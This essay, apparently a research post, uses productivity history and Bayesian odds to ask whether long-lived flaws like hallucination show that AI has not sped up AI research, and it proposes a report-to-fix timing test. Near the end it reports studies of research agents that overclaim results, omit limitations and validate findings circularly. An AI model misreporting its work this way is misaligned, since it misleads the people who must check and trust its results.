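Quarterly productivity growth is too noisy for one quarter to reveal much about any technology. In January 2026 The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* connected growth at a 4.9% annual rate in the third quarter of 2025 with heavy business investment in AI. Revisions later raised that figure to 5.2%, but growth in the next three quarters was 1.6%, 0.8% and 1.4%, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. Growth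 slowed even though AI tools didn't get worse that winter.

Productivity growth also has possible explanations that don't involve AI. Economists in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) point to strong spending, which raises output, and weak hiring, which holds down hours worked. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) mentions early effects of AI only as one possibility, alongside greater efficiency and a better match between workers and jobs. The official productivity measure can't separate these causes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists technology as one of many influences on it, along with investment, management and workforce effort.

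Such data could easily hide a modest effect. Suppose that AI gradually made 5% of all working hours 20% more productive over three years. Productivity growth would be about 0.3 percentage points a year higher, which is half the difference between the recent average and the 2007–2019 average.

The firms in Chen and Stratton's study resemble the early electric factories. They wrote code faster but left the rest of their process unchanged, and their software output didn't keep pace with the faster coding.

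National productivity figures, whether strong or weak, are close to useless for judging whether AI research itself has sped up. Suppose the laboratories employed 20,000 people in a workforce of 160 million, and each contributed ten times as much to the economy as the average worker. Doubling their output would produce a one-time rise in national output of about 0.1%.

### What the precedent supports

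By 1905, electric motors had been in factories for about 20 years without a visible rise in productivity. An observer could have correctly concluded that electricity hadn't yet raised productivity much, but not that it never would.

This distinction matters because the argument from slow fixes draws a conclusion about the present. If AI research resembles the factories of 1905, the sceptic is right that it isn't much faster than it was, and wrong only if he predicts that it never will be. Anyone who argues that research is already much faster needs one of the other explanations, such as gains that users can't see. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled is a claim that research is already much faster. Someone who accepts it shouldn't also use a lag to explain the absence of a general speed-up, although truthfulness in particular could still lag behind other abilities.

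The length of the earlier delays is also a reason not to expect large gains from AI soon. Factories took about 40 years to get large gains from electricity. Computers took nearly 25, counting from the arrival of the microprocessor in the early 1970s. A 25-year delay from the release of ChatGPT would end in 2047, which gives little support to the view that AI will do most AI research within the next few years.

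These comparisons also have a selection problem, because people choose to compare AI with electricity and computers because both eventually produced gains. David himself mentions nuclear energy, which was supposed to make electricity too cheap to meter and didn't. A fair estimate of how often missing gains turn up late must include the technologies that disappointed, just as a fair estimate of how fast flaws disappear must start from a list of flaws drawn up in advance.

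Triplett objected that the comparison with electricity fails even for computers, because computers were getting cheaper much faster than electricity had. David replied that prices had fallen at similar rates, by 7.0% a year for electric power in 1899–1948 and 7.9% a year for computer services in 1987–1993. He also found that the share of unit-drive motors in factory power and the share of computers in business equipment had both grown by about 26% a year during comparable periods. But he warned against reading much into these matches, which are probably coincidences, and wrote that nobody could infer the computer's future path from the dynamo's.

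### Whether an AI laboratory should expect a shorter lag

David's more useful conclusion is that the speed of a transition depends on how hard it is to change everything around the new technology. By that standard, an AI laboratory should adapt quickly. It builds the tool itself, so it doesn't have to wait for a supplier or be persuaded to buy. Its staff understand the technology better than almost anyone and can use a new model months before the public. Most of what they need to reorganise is software, which they can rewrite without rebuilding their premises.

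One way to compare the two cases is to measure the lag in equipment lifetimes. If a factory building lasted 30 years, the 40-year delay was about one and a third lifetimes. If a laboratory replaces its leading model and much of its research code every six months, one and a third lifetimes is eight months. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a delay of decades in manufacturing needn't mean one in AI research.

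Adoption is also far along. AI already writes around 80% of Anthropic's code, well past the halfway point after which David's arithmetic predicts the greatest effect. However, this may be the wrong share to look at. Factory productivity depended most on how many machines had their own motors, and a factory's total electric power was a poor guide to that. The share of code that AI writes is like total electric power. The equivalent of machines with their own motors would be the share of research that a laboratory has reorganised around AI agents, as in the Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment. That share is probably much lower than 80%.

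There are good reasons to expect some delay even in a laboratory. Data centres take years to build, and faster coding does not remove the limits on experiments and human review. The tools also keep changing. David notes that constant innovation in personal computers made it hard for offices to settle into efficient routines, and researchers who get a much stronger model every few months have the same difficulty. He also observes that organisations first used personal computers where they required the least reorganisation, which improved many small tasks but left the overall structure of work unchanged. Laboratories seem to have begun the same way with AI, by using it for coding.

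The computer industry is a closer precedent than the factories because, like AI developers, it made the technology it used. Its products improved rapidly throughout the paradox, while most of its customers saw little benefit from their purchases. This suggests that the maker of a technology can benefit from it sooner than others do. But it doesn't show that computer companies improved their products *because* they used computers, which the argument for AI-accelerated research requires.

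A laboratory should probably expect a lag of a year or a few years rather than decades, and longer for work such as truthfulness, where people must first build better tests. Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, so a lag of that length could still explain missing results in late 2026. But if false answers to open-ended questions are falling no faster at the end of 2028 than they were before 2025, anyone who still believes AI is accelerating research will have to argue either that the lag is much longer or that faster research doesn't help with this flaw.

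## Setting the strength of the evidence with numbers

If AI has doubled the pace of AI research, it is a little surprising when a known flaw is still there a year later. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, can be used to calculate how much that surprise should change someone's mind. Most of the inputs here are guesses, but writing them down shows which ones the argument depends on.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

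The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 50% chance means odds of 1, an 80% chance means odds of 4, and a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. In this form the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of the hypothesis unchanged, so the observation is not evidence for or against it. A ratio of 0.5 halves the odds.

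Suppose a chatbot makes false claims in its long answers about medicine, and this flaw has an 80% chance of lasting the year at the old pace of research. That is close to the usual rate for published flaws. According to Gubailovsky, about 60% of the flaws in the Stanford retest were still noticeable after two years, which means about 77% lasted each year.

Now suppose progress speeds up by a factor of 2. A year then contains as much research as two years at the old pace. If every unit of research has the same chance of producing a fix, the chance that the flaw will still be unfixed at the end of the year is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

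This applies only if the flaw is research-limited and the speed-up reaches the people working on it. The flaw may instead persist because of incentives or the cost to users, or the laboratory may spend its extra speed on something else. Suppose there is a 30% chance that both conditions hold. The flaw's chance of surviving under acceleration is then

0.3 × 64% + 0.7 × 80% = 75.2%

The likelihood ratio is 75.2/80, or 0.94. Someone who started with even odds on acceleration should now have odds of 0.94 to 1, or about a 48% chance.

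Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 1,000 laboratories working at the old pace and 1,000 working at double the pace. After a year, 800 of the first group and 752 of the second still have the flaw. If all we know about a laboratory is that it still has the flaw, the chance that it is working at double the pace is 752 out of 1,552, or 48%.

### Which input matters most

The calculation has three inputs besides the starting odds. If s is the flaw's chance of surviving at the old pace, k is the progress speed-up and q is the chance that faster research helps with this flaw, then

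likelihood ratio = 1 − q + q × s^(k − 1)

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at their values in the example. The speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3, the range that wouldn't have surprised METR at Anthropic.

| Input | Values tried | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival at the old pace (s) | 95% to 50% | 0.99 to 0.85 | 49.6% to 45.9% |
| Progress speed-up (k) | 1.3 to 3 | 0.98 to 0.89 | 49.5% to 47.1% |
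| Chance that faster research helps (q) | 10% to 90% | 0.98 to 0.82 | 49.5% to 45.1% |

The chance that faster research helps, q, affects the result most. It also limits how strong the evidence can be, because the likelihood ratio can never fall below 1 − q. When q is 30%, even a speed-up large enough to fix every flaw that faster research can help with would leave the ratio at 0.7 and the chance of acceleration at 41%. A sceptic who wants to treat a slow fix as strong evidence against acceleration therefore has to show that research is the bottleneck.

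The argument is much stronger against bigger claims. If the claim is that research has become ten times as fast, and q is 90%, the likelihood ratio for one surviving flaw is 0.22, which lowers the claim's probability from 50% to 18%. So a flaw that everybody is trying to fix, and that research could fix, is good evidence against a tenfold speed-up but poor evidence against a doubling.

The starting odds affect the conclusion more than any of the three inputs does. With a likelihood ratio of 0.94, someone who thought acceleration 20% likely moves to 19%, and someone who thought it 80% likely moves to 79%, so they still disagree about as much as before.

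In discussing how sceptical to be at the start, Williams cites the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence as a reason for low odds. The forecasting record counts against setting them too low. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have a proven record of good predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and an AI achieved this in July 2025. If a rival group had said 23%, the result would have moved the odds tenfold towards trusting that group. But this is only one forecast, and people remember it because it was so wrong. Williams is also discussing a larger claim, that superintelligence will soon transform the world. A doubling of research speed at one company is far less extraordinary, so very low starting odds are harder to justify for it.

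### Old flaws are weaker evidence

The example gives every flaw the same chance of surviving at the old pace, but real flaws differ, and the easy ones are fixed first. Suppose that faster research speeds up fixes for 30 of 100 flaws but not for the other 70. At the old pace, each of the 30 has a 45% chance of surviving each year, and each of the 70 has a 95% chance. Overall, 80% survive the first year, as before.

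After three years at the old pace, about 3 of the 30 responsive flaws and 60 of the other 70 are left, so only about one surviving flaw in twenty responds to faster research. If research then doubles in speed, a fourth year of survival has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the first year. People complain most about flaws that have lasted a long time, but those flaws are close to useless for detecting a doubling. Hallucination had already lasted almost three years when the faster pace at Anthropic began.

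A long-lived flaw could become better evidence of slow research if another possible cause of its persistence were removed. For instance, if all the popular tests began to penalise wrong answers and models kept guessing just as often, incentives would be a less plausible explanation and slow research a more plausible one.

### Adding up many flaws

A sceptic can reply that there are many flaws. Likelihood ratios multiply when the observations are independent, which here means that once we know how fast research is going, the survival of one flaw doesn't change the probability that another survives. Twenty independent flaws would be respectable evidence, since their combined ratio would be 0.94^20, or about 0.29, which would lower a 50% probability of acceleration to 22%.

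But flaws aren't independent. Invented quotations, case law and package names probably all come partly from models guessing when they lack the answer, so a single improvement could reduce all three, or a single obstacle could preserve them. Models from different companies also share causes of error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and found cases in all four families where a model failed to use a fact it had demonstrably learned.

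The table shows how much this matters for twenty surviving flaws:

| How the twenty flaws are related | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.29 | 22% |
| The speed-up reaches all of them or none | 0.70 | 41% |
| Four causes, each behind five flaws | 0.78 | 44% |
| One cause behind all twenty | 0.94 | 48% |

In the second row, each flaw still needs its own fix, but a single decision, such as a company putting all its extra research into coding, determines whether acceleration helps with any of them. There is a 70% chance that acceleration makes no difference to any of the flaws, so the likelihood ratio stays above 0.7 however many flaws are listed.

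The calculation should also include the flaws that researchers fixed. In the example, a fix within the year has a 24.8% chance under acceleration and a 20% chance without it, so its likelihood ratio is 1.24. One fix therefore offsets the evidence from between three and four flaws that survive the year. Of twenty independent flaws, we should expect four fixes in a year at the old pace and five at double the pace. Starting from even odds, seeing four fixes would lower the probability of acceleration to 47% and seeing five would raise it to 54%, so with a list of this length, a single flaw can determine whether the evidence favors acceleration.

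A list of flaws on which nothing has been fixed is also suspicious. If each flaw has an 80% chance of surviving the year at the old pace, the chance that twenty independent flaws all survive is only about 1%. Such a list almost certainly leaves out the flaws that disappeared or counts the same problem several times.

### Four hypotheses

So far the choice has been between acceleration and none. Acceleration could take several forms, though, and they don't all predict that flaws will disappear sooner:

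| Hypothesis | Prediction for flaws | Prediction for benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | They disappear at the old pace | Scores rise at the old pace |
| Acceleration aimed elsewhere | They disappear at the old pace, because laboratories spend the extra speed on other work | Scores rise faster for the abilities that laboratories are working on |
| Acceleration only where results can be checked | Miscounted letters and wrong short answers disappear faster, but false claims in long answers don't | Scores rise faster on tasks with clear answers and at the old pace on tasks that need judgement |
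| Acceleration across the board | All research-limited flaws disappear faster | Scores rise faster on both kinds of task |

Persistent flaws count most against acceleration across the board. Suppose we start with a 25% chance for each of the four hypotheses, then see a flaw in long, open-ended answers survive the year, though we know research could fix it. The chance of this was 80% under the first three hypotheses and 64% under the fourth, acceleration across the board. The fourth therefore falls to 21%, and the others rise to 26% each. The flaw was equally likely to survive under no acceleration and under acceleration aimed elsewhere, so flaws of this kind don't show that research hasn't sped up at all.

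Benchmarks do separate those two. If METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic was five times as probable under each of the three acceleration hypotheses as under no acceleration, the probability of no acceleration drops to 7%. Acceleration aimed elsewhere and acceleration only where results can be checked rise to 33% each, and acceleration across the board ends at 27%. A reader who distrusts the redacted evidence might use a factor of two instead, which leaves no acceleration at 15%.

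It is harder to tell whether the acceleration extends to work that computers can't check. Naam points out that benchmark designers need tasks a computer can grade, so they tend to choose clear-cut ones and leave out the messiness of real work. We would therefore expect the benchmark average to rise under any of the last three hypotheses.

Direct tests of open-ended research are still rare, and they measure how good AI is at one moment instead of how quickly it improves. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. This makes the third hypothesis more plausible, since agents that can't yet do open-ended research are unlikely to have sped it up much by themselves. But people who use AI for coding and make the judgements themselves might still do open-ended research faster. Kapoor and colleagues plan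 to repeat the tests regularly with better models, which would show how quickly AI improves as well as how good it is.

### What a flaw today implies about research in two years

A surviving flaw is weaker evidence about the future than about the present, because it bears on the future mainly through what it implies about research now. Suppose the chance that research is much faster in late 2028 is 70% if its speed has already doubled and 40% if it hasn't. With even odds that it has already doubled, the chance for 2028 is 55%. The flaw's survival lowers the chance of a doubling so far from 50% to 48%, which lowers the chance for 2028 from 55% to about 54.5%.

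The AI that does the research in 2028 will also be different. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found for public models, they will be about a hundred times as long in two years. This is far from certain, since Naam found much slower growth on real tasks inside OpenAI. But a forecast for 2028 depends mostly on such trends. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. How believable this is depends on how far the trend continues, which has little to do with whether a flaw survives in 2026.

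Even forecasts for a single year have been poor. Mowshowitz cites a forecast that the speed-up in 2026 would be between 1.15 and 1.3, but METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about 2. If specialists who study research speed directly can miss by that much over a few months, an inference from chatbots' mistakes won't do better over two years.

A flaw today is useful evidence about future research when it gets in the way of that research. *Hallucination* in a chatbot's answer about a minor poet doesn't slow down AI research, but an agent that exaggerates its own results does. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gave AI agents 100 research tasks and recorded how they went wrong:

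| Failure | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed more than the results supported | 77% | 86% |
| Drew conclusions that didn't match the method | 75% | 80% |
| Left out the work's limitations | 70% | 60% |
| Validated results circularly | 68% | 65% |

An agent validates a result circularly when its check assumes that the result is right, for example by testing a method on data that the method produced. As long as agents do this in two-thirds of their projects, people have to check every result. If checking takes a fifth of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up of research to fivefold. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all AI research by the end of 2027 must therefore also expect these failure rates to fall steeply in 2027. If they haven't fallen by that summer, the forecast will be doubtful.

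A flaw would also be informative if it survived a serious attempt by AI researchers to remove it. Suppose a laboratory gave thousands of AI agents a good test for false claims in long answers, plenty of computing power and six months. If the agents failed, incentives and neglect couldn't explain the failure. Either research couldn't fix the flaw, or AI would be much less useful for this kind of research than for coding. The second possibility would also be evidence against rapid progress on other open-ended problems.

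### Common mistakes

Four mistakes can make the evidence look stronger than it is:

1. *Choosing flaws because they lasted.* Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, describe a Google test of elementary questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. They began with failures that people had shared on social media, and they kept a new question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong in four tries. That is sensible for a test of reliability, since a question that every model always answers correctly can't tell them apart, but a critic can't use the results to show that flaws usually last.

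2. *Changing the definition after a fix.* The best five models on Google's test get 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. If a model has to be right across repeated tries and several close variants of each question, the same five average 85.8%. Someone who had asked for correct answers in 2025 and asks for perfect consistency in 2026 will find that the flaw is still there. Consistency is a reasonable thing to want, and businesses need it before they can leave a model unsupervised. But anyone who adopts the stricter standard has to score the older models by it too, and they might turn out to have been far worse.

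3. *Counting one cause several times.* *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) had eight models from seven families work on four projects and judged 258 of their 480 replies unusable, mostly because they left out information that the person who had asked for the work needed. The share ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. A critic could list this as eight flaws at eight models and, with the likelihood ratio from the example, reduce even odds on acceleration to 38%. If the models share a cause, it is one flaw, and the right figure is 48%.

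4. *Reading a fixed flaw as proof of acceleration.* Believers make this one. The lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell by 85% in a year, so this kind of hallucination would count as expired by the standard that Queen and Zou used. But researchers fixed flaws before AI helped them much. With a likelihood ratio of 1.24, one fix raises even odds only to 55%. Even if we were certain that the flaw was research-limited and that the speed-up reached it, the ratio would be 36/20, or 1.8, and the odds would rise to 64%.

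### Measuring the time from report to fix

A much better test is whether the typical time from the first report of a flaw to its fix has shortened since late 2025. This test counts the flaws that were fixed as well as those that lasted, and it compares the current pace of research with its earlier pace. If each flaw has a 20% chance of being fixed each year, half of all flaws are fixed within about 3.1 years, and doubling the pace would shorten that to about 1.6 years.

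Comparing the average fix times of flaws reported before and after October 2025 would give the wrong answer, because the newer flaws have been followed for less time. A flaw reported in December 2025 that is already fixed must have been fixed within a year, while one from 2022 could have taken four. Suppose the chance of a fix stays at 20% a year. Among flaws followed for three years, those that researchers fix take 16 months on average, but among flaws followed for one year, they take 6 months. Fixes would appear to have become almost three times as fast.

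To correct for this, we count the time every flaw spends unfixed, including flaws that are still unfixed today. For each period, we divide the number of fixes by the total time flaws were open. For example, a flaw reported in April 2025 and fixed in April 2026 adds six months of open time to the earlier period, and six months and one fix to the later one. A flaw reported in April 2025 that is still open adds open time to both periods but no fixes. If the later period has twice as many fixes per year of open time, flaws are being fixed twice as fast.

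To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, by the usual statistical standard, the test needs about 66 fixes, 33 in each period. Of Queen and Zou's 50 findings, 22 have expired, so a list about three times as long would be enough if the fixes divided evenly between the periods. Researchers should choose the flaws without looking at what happened to them afterwards, and use new questions to avoid contamination. They should date each fix by the first leading model in which the flaw has nearly disappeared.

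The result could still be misleading. Research takes months to reach a released model, so it is safer to leave out the first few months after the change. Extra staff and chips could also explain a faster rate of fixes, and they could explain part of the faster pace at Anthropic too.

Tracking flaws with checkable answers separately from flaws that need human judgement could help distinguish the hypotheses. If both kinds are disappearing twice as fast, the best explanation is that research has accelerated generally. If only the checkable ones are, the acceleration is probably confined to work with clear answers. If neither rate has changed while benchmark scores keep climbing at the new pace, either laboratories are using their extra speed for something else or a lack of research was never the reason those flaws persisted.
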